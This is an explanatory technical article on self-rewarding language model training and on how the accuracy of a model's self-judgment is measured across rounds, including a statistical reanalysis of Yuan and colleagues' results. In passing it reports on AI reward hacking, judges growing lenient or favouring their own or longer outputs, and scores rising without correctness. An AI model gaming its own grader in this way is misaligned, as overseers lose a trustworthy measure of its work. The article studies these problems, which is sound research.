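# Whether a language model's judgment of its own outputs becomes more or less accurate over rounds of self-training

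## How a model judges and trains on its own answers

In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own answers and is fine-tuned on the grades. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them. Fine-tuning then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the resulting model repeats the procedure. Each pass is a round (many papers say "iteration"), and the model acting as grader is the self-judge.

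In the more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, and the language model trains against that reward model, which stays frozen. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that human preference data may limit the reward model to human-level performance, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model does. Their judge shares all its weights with the language model being trained, so it changes in every round.

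The model trained on round two's labels produces the labels for round three. Each round therefore trains on cleaner labels if the model gets better at telling good answers from bad ones, and passes more mistakes to the next model if it gets worse. The judge's scores can rise in both cases, so the scores alone don't show which is happening. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 under self-training while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

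### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and first gave it ordinary supervised training on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had an earlier fine-tuned version of the model write evaluations of human answers, and kept only the evaluations whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had. Human rankings therefore influence how the model judges before the self-training loop begins, although the model alone produces the preference labels inside the loop.

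A round then begins with new prompts, which in this experiment a separate, fixed chat model wrote. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt and scores each answer out of 5 three times. The average is the answer's final score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair, with the first labelled better and the second worse. If their scores are equal, the pair is discarded.

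Take an invented prompt: "Why does bread dough rise?"

| Answer | Content | Three scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three fluent paragraphs, with the false claim that yeast gives off oxygen | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| B | Two clear sentences: yeast ferments sugar, and the dough traps the carbon dioxide | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | The same explanation with a digression on sourdough | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| D | One correct line: "The yeast makes carbon dioxide" | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

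A and D form the training pair, with A labeled as the better answer. B and C are not used, so an error in their order would make no difference. An error at the top or bottom of the ranking does enter training, and here the label ranks a wrong explanation above a right one. Averaging more scores would not have corrected this, because it reduces random variation between scorings but does not remove a consistent bias toward long, confident answers.

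Training on the preference pairs from all the prompts produces the next model. Yuan and colleagues did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. During each run, they used Claude 2, a model from another company, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop. An outside model therefore influenced which version they kept, but not the preference labels.

### The prompted judge

A self-judge that scores answers because a prompt asks it to is a prompted judge; the literature calls this LLM-as-a-Judge. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues wrote contains an additive rubric, under which an answer collects up to five points:

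1. one point if it is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete;
2. another if it deals with a substantial part of the question;
3. a third if it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way;
4. a fourth if it is clearly written as an AI assistant would write it, direct, comprehensive and well organised;
5. a fifth if it is impeccably tailored to the question, with expert knowledge and nothing extraneous.

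The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. No line of the rubric is only about whether the answer is true. The closest, "expert knowledge", is worth one point in five, which is how answer A could score so well.

When Yuan and colleagues left the judging examples out of the initial training, the model often failed to produce a score in the required format, and the scores it did produce were mostly 4. Because so many answers got the same score, the loop yielded only 541 usable pairs in one round and 429 in the next, from the same number of starting prompts.

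Ties remained a problem in later work with the same rubric. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop in which the much smaller Llama 3 8B writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times. At 5,000 prompts a round, that comes to roughly 385,000 judgments. The researchers averaged each answer's scores because answers of similar quality often received the same score. As training went on, scores also increasingly clustered near the maximum, making answers harder to tell apart.

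### The training step

Most of these loops train on their pairs by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Training lowers this quantity:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w)-\beta\,g(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad\text{where}\quad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

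Here $y_w$ is the winning answer of a pair, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the set of preference pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The function $g$ compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The numerator, $\pi_\theta(y)$, comes from the model in training, which has weights $\theta$. The denominator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, comes from the reference model, a frozen copy that serves as a baseline. In an iterated loop, the reference is commonly the model from the start of the round. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference (Yuan and colleagues used 0.1). The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

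For the bread pair, the model and its reference are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of A by 4 and lowers that of D by 6. The bracket becomes $0.1\times(4+6)=1$ and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. The loss falls to about 0.31 because the model now favours the oxygen story more than it did.

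Two properties of this loss affect how much a judging error harms training. First, the loss ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so a pair that the self-judge scored 4.67 and 2.67 counts the same as one it scored 4.33 and 4.00. Second, Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that a pair gets more weight the further the model is from ordering it as the label does. This is sensible when labels are reliable, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong, but it also means that a false label keeps pulling on the model until the model has fitted it.

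### The implicit reward

DPO also leaves behind a second way for a model to judge its answers, one that needs no rubric. RLHF aims at a high reward with a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model under that aim has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

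$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A, B, C and D and cancels in any comparison between them. The remaining term, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model.

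Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used the implicit reward in the self-rewarding loop. They started with a model that had been through one round of DPO on human preferences, sampled answers from it, paired the answer with the highest implicit reward against the one with the lowest, and trained on these pairs. They then repeated the process, each time using the previous round's model as the reference. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, chose the implicit reward because, they argue, models of about 7 billion parameters follow complex instructions too poorly to serve as prompted judges, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can compute its probabilities.

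After the training step above, A's implicit reward is $0.1\times 4=0.4$ and D's is $0.1\times(-6)=-0.6$, so the implicit reward now ranks A above D, matching the label. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that on pairs from the last round of training, the implicit reward usually repeats the previous model's labels. On new prompts, it is useful only to the extent that those labels taught the model something that also applies there. A prompted judge evaluates each answer anew, and its judgments may differ from the same model's implicit reward.

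Chen and colleagues did not rely on the implicit reward alone either. In their first round, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, a gap they removed by subtracting a small penalty per character from the reward. They regarded the implicit reward as an imperfect proxy for human preferences, so they also mixed human preference pairs from the original DPO training into every round. Unlike the purely self-labelled version, their loop therefore keeps training on human judgments.

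### Why judging might improve, and why it might decay

In a plain self-rewarding loop, the preference pairs contain answers to ordinary prompts but no judgments, so any change in how well the model judges is a side effect of training it to answer.

Yuan and colleagues hypothesized that a model that gets better at following instructions in general should also get better at judging answers by a rubric. Such judging is itself an instruction-following task, since the model has to read an answer, apply the criteria in the prompt and report a number. They offered this hypothesis to explain why their own model's agreement with human rankings rose, and they expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

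*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, under assumptions about the model's confidence, that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof tracks a quantity $\kappa$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's likeliest answer. If a model gives its likeliest answers a probability of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 100, and a single round may well fail to improve the model. At a probability of 0.9, $\kappa$ is about 1.1. Repeated rounds reduce $\kappa$. But the reward in this analysis is $\log\pi(y)$, the model's own log-probability for the answer, so a wrong answer with probability 0.9 earns the same reward as a right answer with probability 0.9. The theorem therefore describes a model becoming more confident in its own answers, which can happen whether or not its judgment of them improves.

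The argument that judgment gets worse starts from the same lack of supervision. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* argues that if training improves only the model's answers, its judging will not improve, and either progress will soon level off or the model will learn to exploit the judge's flaws for higher scores, which is called reward hacking. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that judging may fall short of expectations because nothing trains it directly. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality. The model must still choose one, DPO treats that choice as certain, and the next model labels its own data with any bias it has learned.

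How far such errors build up should depend on their kind. Random mistakes pull in different directions and partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias does not. Length is the clearest example. If the self-judge scores long answers higher, training makes answers longer, and the next round selects the longest among candidates that are already long. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a judge's preference for its own outputs as another bias that self-rewarding loops amplify. A self-judge may also become more lenient, so that its marks rise without any gain in capability. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this risk for graders whose standards shift.

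Recent surveys don't settle whether a model's self-judgment improves with self-training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for both compounding gains and amplified bias. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) says the most consequential open question in this family of methods is whether training a verifier on its own output escapes the circularity of self-judgment or only moves it elsewhere. Self-judgment can improve when training includes an external signal. *StraTA* (2026) describes an agent that learns to flag its own faulty steps in simulated household and shopping tasks. The accuracy of its flags, checked independently by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. However, the agent's self-generated reward had only a small weight relative to a reward for the task's outcome, which plain self-rewarding training lacks.

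## How a self-judge's accuracy is measured

Researchers measure a self-judge's accuracy by giving it answers that already have trusted labels and counting how often its ranking of the answers matches the labels. The labels may come from people, a stronger model or an answer key. There are several ways of counting matches, and the same judge can improve from one round to the next by one method but not by another.

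### Counting pairs

Suppose human annotators rank four answers to a prompt, with P best, then Q, R and S. The self-judge gives P and Q 4 points each, S 3.33 and R 3. Of the $N=6$ pairs of answers, the judge orders $C=4$ as the annotators did (P over R, P over S, Q over R, Q over S), reverses $D=1$ (R and S) and ties $T=1$ (P and Q).

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement, tie counted as a miss | $C/N$ | 67% |
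| Pairwise agreement, tie counted as half | $(C+T/2)/N$ | 75% |
| Pairwise agreement, tie dropped | $C/(C+D)$ | 80% |
| Exact match | whole order identical | no |
| Kendall's tau-a | $(C-D)/N$ | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau-b | $(C-D)/\sqrt{(C+D)\,N}$ | 0.55 |
| Spearman's coefficient | correlation of the two lists of ranks | 0.74 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge orders as the labels do, and here it ranges from 67% to 80% depending on how one tie is counted. Exact match is stricter, since a prompt counts as correct only if the judge's whole order is right. It also depends heavily on the number of answers per prompt, because a random order is right half the time with two answers and one time in 24 with four. In the human-ranked test set that Yuan and colleagues used, prompts had 2.85 answers on average.

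Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Tau compares how many pairs of answers the judge and the annotators put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Spearman's coefficient correlates the ranks themselves. For example, if the annotators rank four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ties the first two and swaps the last two, the judge's ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 4, 3. Spearman's coefficient squares the differences between ranks, so one answer two places out of position lowers the coefficient as much as four answers each one place out. Tau has several versions that treat ties differently, and *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares six of them.

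Without ties, tau carries the same information as pairwise agreement. If $T=0$, then $D=N-C$. Writing $a=C/N$ for pairwise agreement,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N}=\frac{C-(N-C)}{N}=\frac{2C}{N}-1=2a-1.$$

An agreement of 65% is therefore a tau of 0.3, although 0.3 looks much worse. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists Cohen's kappa among the usual agreement measures. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, and it also equals $2a-1$ when a guess is right half the time. The formula still holds for tau when there are ties, as long as agreement and tau treat them the same way. If ties count as half an agreement, the matching version of tau is tau-a, which in this example is $2\times0.75-1=0.5$. If ties are dropped, the matching version is $(C-D)/(C+D)$, which is 0.6.

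For the judge at the start of their loop, Yuan and colleagues report a pairwise agreement of 78.7% and a tau of 0.253, but the formula would give a tau of 0.57. They don't state how they counted ties, and a difference in tie rules could explain the gap. The gap could also arise if they averaged tau prompt by prompt but calculated agreement by pooling the pairs from all prompts, because pooling gives a prompt with four answers six times the weight of a prompt with two.

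### What ties do to a comparison

Suppose the next round's judge keeps the same order but breaks the tie between P and Q. If it puts P first, it gets five of the six pairs right. Its accuracy rises by 17 percentage points if the old tie counted as a miss, 8 if it counted as half right, and 3 if it was dropped. If it puts Q first, it gets four pairs right, and its accuracy is unchanged under the first rule, falls by 8 points under the second, and falls by 13 under the third.

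Giving half credit for a tie matches what a judge would earn on average by guessing, so it neither raises nor lowers the judge's expected score compared with guessing. Dropping ties inflates the score of a judge that ties on hard pairs, but it better reflects the judgments used in training, because self-rewarding loops also discard tied pairs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports both figures, and for one model they differ by almost 15 points. Counting ties as agreement produces even higher scores. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) compares the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on generated interview dialogues. In one comparison, they agreed on 30.5% of cases when both had to give the same verdict, and on 86.5% when a tie from either one counted as agreement.

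Overall agreement can also understate the quality of the training labels. In the example, the judge's overall agreement is 80% at best, but the loop would train only on P versus R or Q versus R, and the annotators order both pairs the same way the judge does.

Tied scores can also inflate rank correlations. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, Spearman's coefficient and most versions of tau are undefined, and in practice researchers leave that prompt out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a machine-translation metric into a few coarse buckets. Hard cases became ties and dropped out, and the average correlation rose by a large margin. The correlation for a self-judge whose scores cluster near the maximum could rise in the same way without anyone intending it.

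Labels can also contain ties, for instance when two answers are both correct. Deutsch and colleagues recommend measuring pairwise agreement, with credit for predicting a tie where the human scores tie. They give an example of six translations with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A metric that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 gets 14 of the 15 pairs right (93%), while one that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gets only 9 right (60%). Tau-b is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77.

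### Accuracy, calibration, consistency and close answers

When a paper reports better judgment, the improvement may be in any of four properties, and a judge can have one without another. Accuracy is how often the judge is right. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy, so a calibrated judge is right on 70% of the pairs where it is 70% confident. Consistency is whether it gives the same verdict when it is run again or in a later round. The fourth property is the ability to tell close answers apart.

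A judge can be consistent and well calibrated without being accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has a consistency rate of 100%. On a test set where the longer answer is better in 55% of pairs, it is also perfectly calibrated if it reports 55% certainty every time, but it is only slightly more accurate than random guessing. A judge that gets 80% of pairs right while reporting 99% certainty on all of them is far more accurate but badly overconfident.

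Agreement among repeated votes gives a rough measure of how certain a label is. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, labels from three language-model votes matched the human consensus on 77.4% of pairs when the votes were unanimous and on 57.9% when they split. The gap is uncertain because each group had only 50 pairs, but more than a fifth of the unanimous labels were wrong, too many to treat those labels as certain in a training set.

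Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Two runs that are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of pairs, and so do two runs that are each 20% accurate with independent errors. The 80% accurate runs would agree on every pair if their errors coincided, and on 60% if their errors never did. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 kept its verdict when two answers swapped places. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the researchers kept the shorter prompt, partly because the more consistent verdicts might not have been more accurate.

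A judge can score well on a fixed test set without being able to tell close answers apart. If 80% of the pairs contain a good answer and a poor one, and the rest contain two answers of similar quality, a judge that gets all the easy pairs right and guesses on the close ones scores about 90%. Its score would stay there in every round, even after the model in training had stopped writing poor answers.

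### Test answers and current answers

A fixed test set uses the same labelled answers in every round, so a change in the score comes from the judge. But training depends on whether the judge is right about the answers the model currently writes, not the ones in the test set.

Even if the judge doesn't change, its accuracy on the model's own outputs can change while its accuracy on a fixed test set stays the same. Suppose it judges 95% of easy pairs of answers correctly and 60% of close ones, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. It scores 77.5% on the test set in every round. If 70% of the model's own pairs are easy in the first round, 84.5% of its training labels are correct. If the model's answers then become more alike and only 20% of pairs are easy by the third round, 67% of the labels are correct.

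Yuan and colleagues and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* both took their human-ranked test answers from the dataset described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), which was built with more than 13,500 volunteers. Volunteers wrote nearly all the messages and ranked competing replies, and the project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's voting method. A self-judge tested on these replies is therefore judging human writing, while the self-training loop uses the model's own writing. This difference may matter, because when Kilcher and colleagues trained reward models on the same rankings, reinforcement learning brought less uniform gains than OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT, whose reward model learned from rankings of model-written answers. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the difference in data partly explains the weaker consistency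 of their results.

Measuring accuracy on current answers takes new labels in every round, which is expensive if people provide them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had no human labels for model-written answers, so it used GPT-4's verdicts on answers the model wrote before training. Those answers are more like the loop's training data than human writing is, but they don't come from the third or fourth round. If researchers label new answers each round, the score changes both because the judge changes and because the pairs get harder or easier. To separate the two effects, they would also have to run the old judge on the new answers.

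### Sampling error

Another sample of test pairs would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share $a$ measured on $n$ independent items as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 80% agreement on 500 pairs, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes that each pair is either right or wrong, so it gives a slightly too large value when ties get half credit.

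Pairs from one prompt are not independent. If a judge's scores put P above Q and Q above R, they necessarily put P above R. And if the judge badly overrates one answer out of four, up to three of the six pairs go wrong together. Six pairs from one prompt therefore usually contain less evidence than six pairs from six prompts. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which on a large test set amounts to

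$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-a)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the judge gets pair $i$ right and 0 if not, and $c$ runs over the prompts. Deviations within a prompt add up before squaring, so errors that come together weigh more. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one, while on another such test it was only 1.1 times as large. For about 500 pairs in groups of six, with a correlation of 0.3 between pairs in a group, it would be 2.8 points instead of 1.8.

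Testing successive models on the same pairs can recover some of this precision. Suppose one round's judge gets 400 of 500 pairs right and the next gets 415, a gain of 3 points. If they were tested on separate sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same 500 pairs, the standard error depends on how many verdicts changed. If the new judge corrected 30 errors and made 15 new ones, the standard error is 1.3 points (ignoring clustering), and the gain is more than twice that. If it corrected 60 and made 45 new ones, the gain is the same but the standard error is 2.0 points, so the result is inconclusive. Readers can calculate this standard error only if the researchers publish the verdicts for each pair, or at least the numbers of corrected and new errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting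 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses both remedies, comparing models on the same questions and resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

These error bars don't account for the wording of the judging prompt, which can affect the result more than the sample does. Yuan and colleagues tried two five-point rubrics on the same model before the training loop began, and pairwise agreement was 65.1% with one and 26.6% with the other. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that also allowed for factors such as prompt phrasing and the choice of judge model. The error bars also don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers reran the whole training loop.

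### How often people agree with each other

A judge's agreement with human labels is an imperfect measure of its accuracy, because people often disagree about which answer is better. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time when ties were allowed, and 81% of the time when only votes that picked a winner were counted. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of 63% and 66% from two earlier studies of assistant answers, and 63% and 67% for English and Spanish summaries. Agreement can be close to chance on more subjective questions. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators agreed only 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive.

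Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, so an agreement of 63% means that $q$ is about 0.755. In this model, a judge that always picks the better answer would match one annotator's labels only about 75% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators about 85% of the time. Annotator errors also make improvements look smaller. A judge with true accuracy $t$ agrees with a single annotator with probability $tq+(1-t)(1-q)$, so a real gain of 10 points is measured as a gain of about 5.

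A model can agree with the majority of human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the language-model judge matched the majority on 72% of pairs, while individual annotators agreed with each other on 56%. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which concerns conversations with dementia patients, derived labels from a language model's scores. These labels matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs, although the raters agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance).

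The calculation assumes that the judge and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. If both favour long answers, the judge can score above 75% by sharing the annotators' bias, and self-training that strengthens the bias will appear to improve judgment. Kilcher and colleagues also report that 89.1% of their annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26, so a judge that matches their rankings has partly learned what that group likes.

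## The first report of rising accuracy, on human rankings

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues reported that the share of answer pairs on which their model agreed with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds of self-rewarding training. The result suggested that a model could become a better judge without further training in judging.

The experiment compares four versions of Llama 2 70B. The baseline had supervised training on 3,200 human-written answers. M1 had the same training plus the 1,630 judging examples. One round of self-training turned M1 into M2, and another turned M2 into M3. The paper calls M1, M2 and M3 iterations 1 to 3, but they include only two rounds of self-training, because M1 had not yet trained on its own verdicts.

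All four versions judged the same held-out answers from a test set of 541 examples from Open Assistant, the volunteer-written dataset. Yuan and colleagues measured agreement, exact match, the two rank correlations, and how often an answer that the judge gave a perfect 5 was also the one that people ranked first ("top-score hits" below).

| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 | Gain from judging examples | Gain from two rounds |
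|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% | 13.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Exact match | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top-score hits | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.070 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.020 | 0.071 |

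### Where the gains came from

Agreement rose by 16.6 points from the baseline to M3, but 13.6 of those points came before self-training began, from training on the judging examples. Yuan and colleagues had drawn these examples from the same dataset as the test and filtered them by the volunteers' rankings, so that part of the gain is ordinary supervised learning from human labels. Self-training added 1.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second.

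In the rank correlations, by contrast, most of the improvement came from self-training. Kendall's tau rose by only 0.020 when the judging examples were added and by 0.071 over the two rounds of self-training, and Spearman's coefficient followed the same pattern. Whether self-training contributed a small part of the improvement or most of it therefore depends on the measure. The two kinds of measure probably give different results because of ties.

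All five measures rose from M1 to M2. In the next round, three rose, exact match did not change, and top-score hits fell by 1.1 points. The measures all come from the same set of scores, so a rise in all five is much weaker evidence than a rise in five separate tests would be.

The answers M3 gave full marks were the volunteers' favourites 43.2% of the time. That is only about 8 percentage points better than picking at random, which would find the favourite about 35% of the time given an average of 2.85 answers per prompt. This matters for training because the loop takes the highest-scoring answer as the winner of each pair.

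### How certain the three-point rise is

Yuan and colleagues give no error bars, but their published figures allow a rough calculation. Each judging example contains one answer to score, so 541 examples at 2.85 answers per prompt come to about 190 prompts. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* supports this reading, since it describes a held-out split of the same dataset with 190 prompts and 580 answers. If nearly all the prompts had two or three answers, they would yield about 513 pairs. A wider spread in the number of answers per prompt would yield somewhat more.

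For 500 independent pairs, the standard error of M1's 78.7% accuracy is about 1.8 points. If M1 and M3 had judged separate sets of pairs, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.5 points, and the 3.0-point rise would be only 1.2 standard errors. Clustering by prompt increases the uncertainty. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt would raise M1's standard error to about 2.3 points. The 13.6-point gain from the judging examples is much larger than these standard errors.

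The rise of 0.071 in tau is also inconclusive. Random orders of two or three answers give tau values with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the judges' values were spread as widely, an average over 190 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the rise would again be about one standard error of the difference. The steady increase from M1 to M3 adds a little evidence of improvement, but three equally good judges would score in rising order by chance one time in six.

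M1 and M3 judged the same answers, so a paired test could be more precise. On 500 pairs, a rise of 3.0 points means M3 got 15 more pairs right than M1. If we ignore the clustering by prompt, that difference would be significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 60 verdicts changed, for example 35 corrected errors and 20 new ones. It seems unlikely that so few changed between two models separated by two rounds of training, especially since the same judge's scores varied from one scoring to the next.

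The paper does not report each model's verdict on each pair, which pairs share a prompt, or the rule for ties, and the test would need all three.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with a larger paired comparison. It applies self-rewarding training to a small Gemma model that judges moral arguments. On the 6,433 pairs that the judge could decide both before and after training, it agreed with the human choice of winner about 82% of the time in both cases. With that many pairs, the simple standard error is about half a percentage point, so the comparison can detect smaller changes in accuracy.

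The 2024 result is therefore reasonable evidence that two rounds of self-training did not make this judge much less accurate, but weak evidence that they made it more accurate.

### Why agreement and tau do not match

Except for the baseline, the reported tau values are far below the $2a-1$ that a pairwise agreement of $a$ would imply without ties.

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
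| Tau implied by agreement, without ties | 0.302 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| Reported tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Yuan and colleagues give no rule for ties, but the low exact-match rates imply that the models must often have given answers equal scores or failed to give a valid score. A judge that ordered the answers at random, without ties, would get the whole order right on at least 22% of these prompts, because there are only two possible orders for two answers and six for three. All four models scored below 15%, although their rank correlations show that they did better than random.

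It also follows that ties weren't counted as misses in the agreement figures. If they had been, M3's 81.7% would mean that about 94 of the 513 pairs were wrong. Even if each wrong pair came from a different prompt, M3 would have got the complete order right on at least half of the 190 prompts, but it did so on only 14.3%. Averaging agreement prompt by prompt leads to the same conclusion. The calculation most likely dropped tied pairs or gave them some credit.

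Suppose agreement, $a$, excluded pairs that the judge tied, while tau kept them in its denominator, as tau-a does. Then tau equals $(2a-1)$ times the share of pairs the judge ordered, which would be $0.253/0.574=44\%$ for M1 and $0.324/0.634=51\%$ for M3. If so, M3 ordered more pairs than M1 and also got more of the ordered ones right, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real improvement than agreement alone.

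The same assumption makes the jump from the baseline to M1 look less impressive. The baseline would have ordered 77% of pairs, so some of the 13.6 points would have come from M1 giving equal scores to pairs that the baseline had ordered wrongly. This reconstruction is uncertain because exact match rose from the baseline to M1, which would be unlikely with so many new ties. Pooling gives prompts with many answers more weight in the agreement figures, so it could also explain part of the gap, but only if the judge did much better on those prompts than on the rest.

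If the agreement figures do leave out ties, each one covers a different subset of the test pairs, depending on which pairs the judge scored as ties. Publishing the share of ties beside each percentage would have shown how much the subsets differ.

### Another prompt, another accuracy

The wording of the judging prompt changed the measured accuracy far more than self-training did. Yuan and colleagues first tried a five-point prompt from earlier work, which describes an answer at each score and asks the model to choose the description that fits. They then wrote the additive rubric and tested both prompts on the baseline model.

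| Measure | Multiple-choice prompt | Additive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 26.6% | 65.1% |
| Exact match | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Top-score hits | 23.5% | 39.6% |
| Spearman's coefficient | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.16 | 0.23 |

The difference in agreement is 38.5 points, nearly 13 times the gain from two rounds of self-training. The negative rank correlations mean the model tended to score worse answers higher. Ties alone can't explain this, because a judge that tied often and otherwise guessed would have a correlation near zero. Yuan and colleagues think the multiple-choice format made it hard for the model to break the task into smaller questions about separate aspects of an answer, which the additive rubric does for it.

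An accuracy figure therefore describes a model using a particular prompt. M1's judging examples all used the additive rubric, as did every later judgment in the loop. Yuan and colleagues don't report how M1, M2 and M3 did with the multiple-choice prompt, so accuracy could have risen because the models got better at judging answer quality or only because they got better at using one rubric. Testing all three models with several prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

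They also chose the better prompt using the same test set on which they later compared the models. This may have slightly inflated the measured accuracy overall, but it gives M3 no obvious advantage over M1.

Later models' judgments also depend on the prompt. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, several models judged the same 1,920 answers to programming problems, which the researchers also checked with unit tests. For the same answers, Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one.

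### Better instruction-following as an explanation

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to the model getting better at following instructions in general, since the pairs it trains on in the loop contain no judging tasks. When they mapped the training texts by similarity, the judging examples lay in a different region from the rest.

The paper's other results partly fit the rise in judging accuracy. GPT-4, comparing answers to 256 test prompts, preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 to M2 in 11.7%, with the rest tied. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. But if M3 was a better judge, this was probably not because it knew more, since scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell or stayed about the same. From M1 to M3, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.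 On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it stayed at about 69%.

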